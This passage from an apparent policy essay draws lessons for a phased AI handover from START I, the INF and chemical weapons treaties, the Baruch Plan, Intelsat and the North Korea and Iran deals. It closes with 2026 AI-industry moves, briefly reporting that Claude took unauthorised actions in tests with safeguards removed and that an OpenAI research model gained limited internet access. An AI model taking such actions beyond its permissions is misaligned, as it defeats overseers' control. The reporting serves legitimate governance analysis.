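The voluntary cuts of 1991 were fast, but neither side was obliged to take a next step. Two months before Bush announced the first of them, he and Gorbachev had signed START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which fixed seven years of cuts in long-range nuclear weapons in advance, with dates, numbers and inspections. The United States and Russia completed the cuts on time, so START I is the most encouraging precedent for a phased transfer, although the conditions that helped it succeed are hard to find in AI.

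### The START I schedule

START I limited each side's deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and the warheads they carried. The treaty text (U.S. State Department, *START Treaty*) sets the same ceilings for both sides at three, five and seven years after entry into force. The treaty took effect on 5 December 1994, so the phases ended on 5 December in 1997, 1999 and 2001. The table compares the ceilings with the actual levels at the start and finish, which come from the U.S. State Department's fact sheet *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001).

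| | Missiles and bombers | All warheads | Warheads on missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| American level, 1994 | 1,838 | 8,824 | 6,793 |
| Former Soviet level, 1994 | 1,956 | 9,568 | 8,638 |
| **Ceiling after three years** | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| **Ceiling after five years** | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| **Ceiling after seven years** | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |
| American level, 2001 | 1,238 | 5,949 | 4,812 |
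| Former Soviet level, 2001 (projected) | 1,140 | 5,520 | 4,900 |

The first phase was very easy to meet. The United States was already below all three of its ceilings on the day the treaty took effect, and the former Soviet states had three years to remove 418 of their 9,568 warheads. A side that did only what each deadline required would have left 1,950 warheads to remove in the last two years, which was 69% of the total cut required of the United States and 55% of the total required of the former Soviet states.

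START I took effect 40 months after it was signed. The Soviet Union broke up during that time, and the negotiators had to bring in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited some of its weapons. Old missiles kept going out of service during the talks. The United States began removing Minuteman II missiles from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri in July 1992 and started destroying the base's 150 silos a year before the treaty took effect, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists.

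START I left its largest cuts until last, whereas the recommendation from game theory is to make irreversible concessions in shrinking steps. This was tolerable because cheating at the end would have gained little. If one side had stayed at the second ceiling of 7,950 warheads while the other went down to the third, 6,000, the side with fewer warheads could still have destroyed the cheater. The treaty was also due to run for 15 years, so inspections continued for eight years after the final cut, and both governments expected to negotiate further treaties.

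The treaty set equal ceilings but required unequal cuts. Soviet missiles were heavier and could lift far more, so the limit on total missile payload required the former Soviet states to cut theirs by 39%, while the United States was already well below it. The part of the agreement closest to a steady series of equal steps was a side letter, summarised by PNND, a network of parliamentarians, in which Moscow promised to eliminate 22 launchers for its largest missile, the SS-18, every year for seven years.

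The negotiators also had to agree on what to count. They assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many a particular missile carried, and assumed every deployed launcher held a missile. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles usually counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, but a bomber with only shorter-range nuclear weapons counted as one. Bleek's *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* points out that these rules slightly undercounted the real arsenals. They were still useful because each side could work out the other's total from things it could see.

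### Inventories and inspections

Before the cuts began, the two sides exchanged inventories of their weapons and the sites that held them. From 1 March 1995, inspectors had 120 days to check these lists at the sites. Each side then had to send regular updates and notify the other when it moved, converted, tested or eliminated a weapon. The messages went through a permanent communication centre in each country, and the receiving side had to acknowledge them within an hour.

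The treaty provided for 12 kinds of inspection and exhibition. Several inspections checked the numbers of weapons in the original lists, in later updates, at new sites, and among mobile missiles returning from exercises. Others let inspectors confirm that a side had destroyed a weapon, closed a site, or left a closed site unused. Inspectors could also check that a missile carried no more warheads than the rules assigned to it, and visit a suspect site to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles. In the exhibitions, each side showed the other its types of missile and bomber so that inspectors would recognise them later. Inspectors could also continuously monitor factories that made mobile missiles, since these were the easiest to hide.

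Much of the remaining verification relied on satellites. Both sides promised not to interfere with them or hide weapons from them. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display certain mobile launchers or bombers in the open, starting within 12 hours. Each side also had to broadcast technical measurements during its missile tests without encryption and hand over the tapes afterwards, except for a small number of exempt tests each year.

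Each verification method could catch violations that the others missed. To keep an illegal mobile missile, a government would have had to get it past factory inspectors, hide it from satellites and leave it off every list. AI has partial equivalents for most of these checks. But unlike missile inspectors, inspectors with full access to an AI model could leave with something close to a copy of it.

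### If one side fell behind

START I set no penalties for missed deadlines. Either side could call a joint commission meeting to discuss compliance. Either could also leave the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests". General treaty law also lets a state suspend its own obligations after a serious breach by the other side.

In a crisis, a government that felt threatened had the milder option of dispersing its missiles, submarines and bombers for as long as it liked. During the dispersal, it could suspend inspections, most notifications and the destruction of its own weapons without breaking the treaty. The tally of weapons already destroyed did not change, and inspections resumed four days after the government announced that the dispersal was over. A handover agreement could copy this clause so that a frightened Partner could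 pause without accusing anyone. But a Leader whose models kept improving could easily use a pause without a time limit to renege.

The treaty set ceilings to be met by fixed dates, so uneven progress between those dates didn't matter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* reported in the treaty's first years that the United States had eliminated 54% of the warheads it needed to remove and was ahead of Russia. The United States had no reason to stop and wait, as a government playing tit-for-tat might have, because Russia had not missed a deadline.

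Both sides met the final deadline. In a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced, Russia reported having 1,136 missiles and bombers and 5,518 warheads. It also had "questions" about whether some treaty obligations had been fulfilled, but expected to settle them soon. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had transferred all their warheads to Russia by 1996. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the two presidents signed the schedule, but the schedule survived the change of government, which no voluntary series of gestures in the Cold War did for long.

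### A faster treaty and a slower one

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave the two countries three years to destroy them. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because inspectors can prove a violation by finding a single missile, without knowing how many others exist. Telling banned missiles from permitted ones was the hard part. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so American inspectors lived beside the factory and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The treaty allowed this monitoring for up to 13 years, a decade longer than it took to destroy the missiles. The same kind of monitoring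 would suit the few factories that make advanced AI chips.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, was much slower. Each country with chemical weapons had to destroy fixed percentages of its most dangerous stocks over ten years while international inspectors watched, and both Russia and the United States missed deadlines. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes in all and the United States about 28,000. Destroying equal percentages narrows such a gap. Once both had destroyed 45%, the difference would have shrunk from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600.

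| Share destroyed | Original deadline | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | 2003 | On time |
| 20% | April 2002 | 2007 | On time |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2009 | 2007 |
| 100% | April 2007 | September 2017 | July 2023 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed extensions only until April 2012, and Russia and the United States both missed that deadline too. The other members kept the ban in place and let the two countries continue destroying their stockpiles under closer reporting. This was sensible because the delays came from the cost of safe destruction, technical problems and local opposition to incinerators, and the aging weapons gave their owners no advantage while under inspection. In 2023, the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition in Kentucky, eliminating the world's last declared stockpile.

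A Leader that delivered AI even one year late, let alone 16, would gain from the delay, and its Partners could not easily tell a real technical problem from an excuse. Forgiving delays, which saved the chemical weapons schedule, would therefore be dangerous in a handover.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the limits of a schedule based on declarations. In September 2017, inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, a Soviet-designed nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia.

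### Irreversible steps that keep both sides equal

Destroying a missile silo and handing over model weights are both irreversible, but destroying a silo gives a rival government nothing it can use. If the rival then destroys one of its own, the balance between them is the same as before, with one fewer silo each. If the exchange stops halfway, each side still has fewer weapons than it started with, and at worst one is a single step ahead.

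When one side shares weights or training methods, the other gains them and keeps them if the exchange stops. Disclosure may be the fairer result when the Partners start far behind, since its purpose is to make them more equal. But irreversible steps were bearable under START I because neither side had to strengthen the other to show good faith, whereas disclosure does strengthen the receiver.

Chips are the part of an AI project most like a missile silo. Two governments could destroy them in matched batches, or let old ones wear out and agree not to replace them, while inspectors watched. These reductions would help with pacing, or with closing the Partners' own projects, but would not transfer anything. They also wouldn't keep the two sides equal for long if one had better algorithms and kept improving them.

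START I's cuts were only partly irreversible. The two countries had to destroy launchers but could keep the warheads they removed. Bleek reports that by 2001 the United States had more than 5,000 warheads in reserve and Russia had stockpiled more than 13,000. In 1997 the two governments agreed to consider destroying removed warheads under a future START III, but never concluded that treaty. Either country could therefore put stored warheads back on missiles with room for them, a step that planners call uploading.

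### How the series ended

START II, signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads in two phases. START I had survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, but START II never entered into force, mainly because Russia objected to American plans for missile defence. The treaty did not limit missile defences, but they affect how useful each remaining missile is.

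The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was much looser and had no phases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, it relied on START I for verification and let either side leave on three months' notice. Its only deadline, 31 December 2012, was also the day it expired, so the treaty offered governments no reward for meeting the limit. New START replaced it in 2011, before anyone could find out whether that mattered. New START gave both sides seven years to reduce to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with no interim ceilings, and both met the deadline in 2018.

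New START's verification broke down before its limits did. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, blaming US travel restrictions on Russia, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Russia suspended its participation early in 2023, after a year of war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that Russia also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces that March. Washington withheld its own data in return.

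New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

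Those six months produced little. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, that no dialogue was under way, and that Moscow saw no point in offering anything further. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July that the United States was not yet speaking openly of adding warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to upload stored ones and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use, according to Mamrov's report for Russian state media, *Гатилов* (2026). American analysts have openly argued for uploading, including Balzer (2026) in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*. In September, American defence officials were also previewing a push for tactical nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

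Without inspections or data exchanges, neither country can easily show that it is still within the old limits. Satellite images show how many silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads are on each missile. It is therefore unclear whether the steps that START I left reversible are still in place, but the silos that the two countries blew up in the 1990s have not been rebuilt.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). That morning Trump said China had responded to the suggestion that it stop building weapons by saying it would if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing". China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia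 have more than 5,000 each (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

On 5 December the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he doubted that reviving earlier nuclear agreements with the United States would be useful. Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026) reports his argument that if Washington wants to bring in China, Russia can't ignore the British and French arsenals. Equal ceilings worked when there were two sides of about the same size. The United States, Russia and China now disagree about whom to count and what an equal sacrifice would be, and an AI handover would begin with the same dispute.

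### A schedule for something that grows

START I set fixed ceilings, and a warhead was worth about as much in 2001 as in 1994. But a promise to give the Partners a particular AI model in seven years would be nearly worthless, because everyone would have better models by then. At the six-month doubling time used in the time budget, the Leader's advantage would grow about a hundredfold in the 40 months between START I's signing and its entry into force, and more than 16,000-fold over the treaty's seven-year schedule.

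A handover would therefore need moving targets, such as a release delay that the Leader shortens from 12 months to six and then to three. These targets remain meaningful as the technology improves, but they are much harder to check because the Leader may secretly have a better model. The START inventories stayed useful for years because silos don't move and their number doesn't grow, whereas an inventory of AI models could be out of date by the end of a 120-day inspection.

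Verifying an AI handover also leaves a smaller margin for error, because a single hidden model could outweigh everything the Leader had shared. If Russia had hidden 50 warheads, it would have gained almost nothing against an American force of 6,000, so the inspectors only had to be good enough to catch large violations.

START I's slow opening would be the worst part to copy. The United States could get through the first three years without doing anything new, which did Russia little harm because neither arsenal was improving quickly. In the time budget's basic example, the Leader stops preferring to share after six months, so a first phase as long and as easy as START I's would continue for two and a half years after that.

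## Staged bargains between a stronger and a weaker side

Under START I, two sides of similar strength gave up the same kind of weapon. A Leader and its Partners would start unequal and exchange different things, such as access to a model for the closure of a rival laboratory. Four earlier bargains were similarly unequal. In two, the Baruch Plan for atomic energy and the satellite organisation Intelsat, the United States led in a new technology and offered to share control of it. In the other two, North Korea and Iran agreed to limit their nuclear programmes in return for fuel or relief from sanctions. Their position was like that of Partners who stop their own AI work and wait for the Leader to do what it promised.

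### The Baruch Plan, 1946

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. A board of consultants to the State Department, chaired by David Lilienthal, proposed handing this monopoly to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would spread these plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

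Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever happened, so the transfer would only speed up a loss that was coming anyway. They put the steps in roughly this order:

1. During the talks, the United States discloses enough theory for other governments to judge the plan.
2. Once a treaty is in force, the Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them. All members tell it what they know about the subject.
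3. At dates left to negotiation, the United States gives up its production plants, its stocks of bomb material, its weapons laboratory and its bombs. Knowledge of weapons research can wait until the Authority needs it.

The United States could not take back what it disclosed in the first step, but the consultants thought the disclosure might save a rival about a year, or perhaps no time at all. Most of the American advantage lay in factories, stockpiles and experienced staff, which would stay in the country until late in the process. An AI Leader couldn't disclose information first as safely, because a rival with enough chips could use the Leader's training methods at once.

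*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the consultants had not wanted to write about stages at all because they feared a schedule would build distrust of other nations into the plan. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, insisted on one. Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of science, argued that the United States had sent its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so a transfer in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. The United Nations had already adopted the idea behind GRIT, 13 years before Osgood's first article on it. It wrote in the resolution setting up the talks that completing each stage would "develop the necessary confidence of the world before the next stage is undertaken".

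President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how. It would do so only once the controls were working and the members had agreed on punishments for violators, which no country could veto.

This order exposed the Soviet Union first. The survey would show where its uranium was, and inspections could show an enemy what to bomb, while American factories went on making weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned the Soviet secrets and then stopped before giving up much of its own. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He wrote that the Soviets had only two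 cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days after Baruch's speech. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a 1946 press report, governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violators within six months, while a committee studied how to check compliance. The United States would have taken the first risk, because it was the only country with atomic weapons to destroy, and it would have received a promise and a Soviet law in return.

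The negotiators never agreed on whether the United States should give up its bombs before or after safeguards were in place. When the Soviets asked for a date, they were told only that it would come once the safeguards made every country secure. The majority's plan let the UN's Atomic Energy Commission decide when each stage was complete, and the United States could usually count on most of the votes there. According to Wu, the delegates could not even agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, because the fuel inside was the dangerous part and both sides wanted to keep it for peaceful use.

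At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* records that Gromyko had asked again for an early ban on the morning of the vote. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1948 Moscow offered to bring the ban and the controls into force together. This settled part of the dispute over which should come first, but the majority still thought the inspections Moscow proposed were too weak. The talks stopped in November 1949.

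The American arsenal grew during the talks, from 13 bombs at the end of 1947 to about 50 a year later, so the last step in Baruch's sequence became a larger sacrifice each month. Technical change also undermined the plan. According to a document published by the U.S. State Department, developments since 1946 had profoundly altered the assumptions behind the control reports by 1950.

A better order of steps might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as later saying he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined and say both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda by mid-1946. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The dispute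 over stages gave each side a respectable reason to refuse, though it may not have been the real reason.

For AI, Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouragement from how far the idea got. Officials of a country with a nuclear monopoly seriously considered giving it up, which would have seemed naive a few years earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that a nuclear arsenal gains little further strategic value once it can survive an attack and strike back, so a country that falls behind can still reach a safe position, as the Soviet Union eventually did. AI has no obvious threshold of that kind, so partners in a failed handover might never reach a point where being second stops mattering.

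### Intelsat, 1964 to 1979

Intelsat is the clearest case of a technological leader giving up majority control. In 1964 the United States was the only Western country that could put a communications satellite into a high orbit, and Congress had created a private company, Comsat, to represent the country in a worldwide system. The founding governments set up Intelsat under an interim agreement that opened for signature and took effect on 20 August 1964 (UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966)).

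Comsat started with 61% of the shares. Western European members had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the remaining 8.5%. New members could take up to 17%, which would reduce the founders' shares proportionally, so Comsat's share could not fall below 50.6%. Votes were allocated by share. Important decisions needed the agreement of the largest shareholder and of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes between them, so Comsat had a veto and needed only modest support to pass a decision. Comsat also managed the system from day to day.

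The other members accepted these terms because they were temporary. European governments expected their own space industries to catch up and had pressed for a chance to renegotiate. The interim agreement called for a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, with the aim of bringing them into force a year later. Negotiations took longer than planned, and the permanent agreements took effect only in February 1973. The interim terms continued until then, so the three-year delay favoured Comsat.

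The permanent terms, set out in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), tied each member's investment share to its share of the traffic and gave every state one vote in an assembly that dealt with general policy and amendments.

Under the second change, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board that ran the organisation, however much it had invested. The board could approve a proposal with two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could normally block one. But the board could also approve a proposal if all but three of its governors agreed, whatever their shares. The United States could therefore block most proposals alone or with a little help, but not one that nearly everyone else wanted.

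Finally, Comsat lost its role as manager. It kept running the technical side under a six-year contract, while an international staff took over the other work. A director general became chief executive at the end of 1976, and Comsat's contract ended in February 1979. By then its share had fallen to about a quarter, too little to block a two-thirds vote alone.

After 1973 the transfer no longer depended on Washington's goodwill. The formula reduced the American share as other countries made more calls by satellite, with no new decision needed each year. The management contract also had an end date.

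The business was valuable enough to keep everyone in it. On its fifteenth anniversary, Comsat reported that satellites carried about two-thirds of all transoceanic communications and that the price of a call from New York to London had fallen from $12 to $5 or less. The United States also gained from having partners to share the cost, since, according to a later U.S. Senate report, only an intergovernmental body had initially been willing to bear the financial risk of a global system.

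Comsat also depended on those partners' markets. A satellite link to London is useless without a ground station and a telephone network at the other end, and foreign governments owned most of these. They could have kept their traffic on undersea cables. Intelsat's membership grew from 19 countries in 1964 to 109 in 1983, and each new member gave American callers more places to reach, so the United States needed its partners more as the transfer went on. An AI Leader may need its partners less as its transfer goes on, and Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" schedules the renegotiation for a time when this could already have happened.

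The United States gave up less than one would expect from the voting figures. American companies still built most of the satellites, and the American government still controlled the rockets. When France and Germany wanted to launch their own satellite, Symphonie, the American government agreed only on condition that they didn't use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This experience encouraged Europe to develop the Ariane rocket, which first flew in December 1979. So the United States handed over control of a shared service but kept much of the technology behind it. The nearest equivalent for AI is giving the Partners votes over a joint data centre, not copies of the weights.

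### North Korea, 1994 to 2009

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. They held enough plutonium for several bombs. In October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, under which the two sides would trade small steps first and large ones at the end.

| Stage | North Korea | United States and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Freezes its reactors and its plutonium plant under inspection | Begin deliveries of fuel oil |
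| Construction | Keeps the freeze and stores the spent fuel | Supply 500,000 tonnes of oil a year and build the ordinary parts of two modern reactors |
| Before the key nuclear parts arrive | Lets inspectors account fully for its past plutonium | Prepare to ship the parts |
| As the parts arrive | Sends the spent fuel abroad | Install them |
| Completion, with a target of 2003 | Finishes dismantling its old plants | Finish the second reactor |

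The steps were carefully designed so that neither side had to make its largest concession before the other was close to doing the same. The most valuable parts of the new reactors would stay outside the country until inspectors had answered the questions about the past.

The first stages held for eight years. Inspectors lived at Yongbyon, and the plutonium plant stayed shut. But the American side soon fell behind. Congress, which changed hands a few weeks after the signing, disliked paying for the oil, and shipments often came late. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the construction, and their quarrels with the North over a submarine landing and a missile test caused further delays. Workers poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, a few months before the target year for completing them.

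North Korea was also cheating by secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb that the inspectors at Yongbyon would not see. American officials confronted it in October 2002. It later denied the charge, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. The oil shipments stopped in November 2002. In December North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors, and by February 2003 the reactor was running again.

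North Korea could return to making plutonium within months because the spent fuel had never left the country. But the freeze left two much larger reactors, unfinished in 1994, to decay so badly that North Korea never completed them.

A second attempt began with the Six-Party Talks, which also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. In a joint statement of September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons, and the parties agreed to move in phases on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". This is close to tit-for-tat, but the parties did not specify which action matched which. The other parties agreed to discuss a civilian reactor for North Korea "at an appropriate time". The United States said this meant after disarmament, and the next day North Korea said it would not disarm without the reactor.

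American agencies were also pursuing conflicting policies. Four days before the joint statement, the US Treasury had named a bank in Macau as a money-laundering concern, which led to the freezing of about $25 million in North Korean funds. North Korea stayed away from the talks for a year and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. In February 2007 it agreed to shut down Yongbyon within 60 days in return for 50,000 tonnes of oil. It missed the deadline by three months because it was waiting for the $25 million, which other banks were afraid to handle.

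In the next, larger phase, North Korea was to disable its plants and declare all its nuclear programmes by the end of 2007, and the other countries would supply up to a million tonnes of oil or its equivalent. North Korea slowed the work when the oil came late. It handed over a declaration in June 2008, six months late, and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

The sequence then broke down over verification. The United States had agreed to remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, but delayed to get rules for checking the declaration. North Korea argued that such checks belonged to a later phase and began to reassemble its equipment. The United States removed it from the list in October after a partly verbal understanding. In December North Korea refused to agree in writing to sampling. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned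 a rocket launch, it expelled the inspectors, and in May it tested another bomb.

Both attempts stopped just before the steps that would have revealed what North Korea had hidden. The earlier steps had involved a known site, where compliance was easy to see. The televised demolition of the cooling tower provided no evidence about a uranium plant somewhere else. Undeclared AI models would pose the same problem.

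### Iran, 2015 to 2025

The Iran nuclear deal began with an interim bargain that came close to Schelling's method. From January 2014, Iran stopped its most advanced enrichment and diluted some of its more highly enriched uranium. In return it received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in eight instalments, two of which depended on inspectors confirming progress on the dilution. Both sides kept to these terms while negotiating a full agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the European Union.

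The full deal was concluded in July 2015 and took effect that October. Its schedule required Iran to make its main nuclear cuts before it received further sanctions relief. Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,100, shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. These steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. On 16 January 2016 inspectors confirmed that the work was complete, and the main sanctions ended or lapsed the same day.

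Iran was therefore exposed first, for about three months. It also faced a longer-lasting risk, because its concessions were harder to undo than the American ones. Most of the American relief consisted of waivers that the president had to keep renewing. The deal scheduled firmer commitments for October 2023, when the American administration was to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions laws and Iran was to seek ratification of stricter inspections. Limits on Iran's enrichment would expire between 10 and 15 years after the start.

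President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. One of his main objections was that the limits expired, which was part of why Iran had accepted them. The other parties stayed in, but most large European companies left Iran because they could not risk losing the American market. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand. A promise from several Partners is worth little if one of them leaves and controls what the others need to keep the promise.

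Iran kept complying for a year. In May 2019 it started to undo its concessions in announced steps about 60 days apart, and said it would reverse each step if it got the promised trade. It exceeded the limit on its uranium stock, then the limit on enrichment level, and then broke the restrictions on centrifuge research. Later it resumed enrichment at an underground site and dropped the cap on the number of centrifuges. These steps resembled Osgood's plan, but were used to apply pressure. The United States responded with more sanctions.

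Talks to restore the deal began in 2021. Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, and the Biden administration replied that it could not bind its successors. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and its scientists had learned to run much better centrifuges. Returning to the deal's limits would not have removed this knowledge.

The deal included a "snapback" of sanctions that no later president could weaken. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto over punishments, but the negotiators of 2015 used the veto to help restore them. If a party complained to the Security Council of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, two months after Israel and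 the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites and seven weeks before the power was due to expire. The sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

Snapback worked as its designers intended, but it protected only one side. When the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran's remedy was to stop meeting its own obligations, which hurt it more than it hurt the United States. An agreement with an AI Leader would need an automatic penalty that the Leader also feared, such as a halt to chip deliveries that ended only if the Partners voted to resume them.

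### Which bargains reached the end

| | Stronger side gives | Weaker side gives | Exposed first | Easily undone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Theory, then plants and bombs | Its uranium secrets and its bomb project | Soviet Union | Most American steps until the last | No stage began |
| Intelsat | Majority of votes, then management | Capital, traffic and ground stations | Partners, who invested under an American majority | Little after 1973 | Completed three years late |
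| North Korea | Oil, reactors, eased sanctions | A freeze, then disabled plants | North Korea, slightly | The freeze, within months | Broke twice, before full checks |
| Iran | Relief from sanctions | Uranium, centrifuges and access for inspectors | Iran | American relief, within months | United States left in the third year |

Only Intelsat reached its last step. A schedule alone doesn't explain this, because the Iran deal had a more detailed one. Verification doesn't explain it either. Iran accepted some of the most thorough inspections any state has allowed, and they worked, but the United States, which was not under inspection, left the deal. Intelsat needed very little checking, since every member could see the votes and the telephone traffic.

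In the Iran and North Korea deals, the American concessions that would have been hardest to withdraw were scheduled late, and a change of government or a quarrel came before they were made. The Senate had not approved either deal as a treaty, so opponents could present each as one president's policy. Intelsat's permanent agreement, by contrast, wrote the American loss of control into the organisation's rules within nine years of its founding. If the United States had left Intelsat, it would have lost its place in a network that most of its foreign callers used, whereas leaving the Iran deal did it little harm that voters would notice, at least at first.

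These are only four cases, and Intelsat, the one that succeeded, differs from the others in almost every respect. Its founding members were mostly American allies, its satellites carried telephone calls, and nobody feared that losing a vote on its board would lead to military defeat. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own system in 1971. We therefore can't tell whether Intelsat succeeded because of its formula, its profits or the friendliness of its members. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed.

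A Leader and its Partners could still copy some of the rules, such as a cap on the Leader's votes, an end date for its management contract and a formula that reduces its share over time. But the formula would matter a great deal. Tying votes to usage reduced American control because telephone traffic grew faster abroad. The same rule would increase a Leader's share if the Leader ran most of the AI systems on a shared project's chips.

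## First moves and responses among AI companies and governments

In the second half of 2026, American AI companies began making public concessions to their rivals and critics, such as letting in outside inspectors and publishing figures they had kept secret. The United States and China also started talking about AI risks during this period. These moves are much smaller than a handover, but they give a first indication of whether concessions in AI get a response. The table lists the main moves.

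| Move | Announced in advance? | Cost to the side making it | Can outsiders check it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter on pacing, July | No | Small | Yes | Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic call for slower progress in September |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September | Yes | Outsiders see secrets and may report bad news | Partly, through reports that Anthropic can censor | A White House accord asks the industry for similar steps |
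| White House Accord, September | Yes, with deadlines added in December | Small so far | Not until auditors start work | Six companies accept the deadlines |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | Yes | Almost none | Poorly | Both governments speak up for human control in November |
| OpenAI's loss curve, 22 November | No | Rivals learn how fast it is moving | Not independently | Anthropic publishes its own 12 days later |
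| Anthropic's six-week training delay | No, it had already begun | A later product | Only with inside access | Too recent to tell |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Yes | Slower research | Only with inside access | Too recent to tell |

### Repairs and offers

Before any of these moves, Anthropic had taken a step in the other direction by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy originally committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic released a substantially changed version on 24 February, mainly citing a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Little apart from its reputation had held the company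 to the earlier promise. A Leader's promise to share control would be just as easy to revise if it were only a statement of policy.

In July, employees of the frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing required little of them, but some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed, and the company said it would explain within weeks how it planned to contribute, according to Fortune (2026).

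By then Anthropic had paused some training because Claude had taken unauthorised actions during tests in which the company had removed its normal safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

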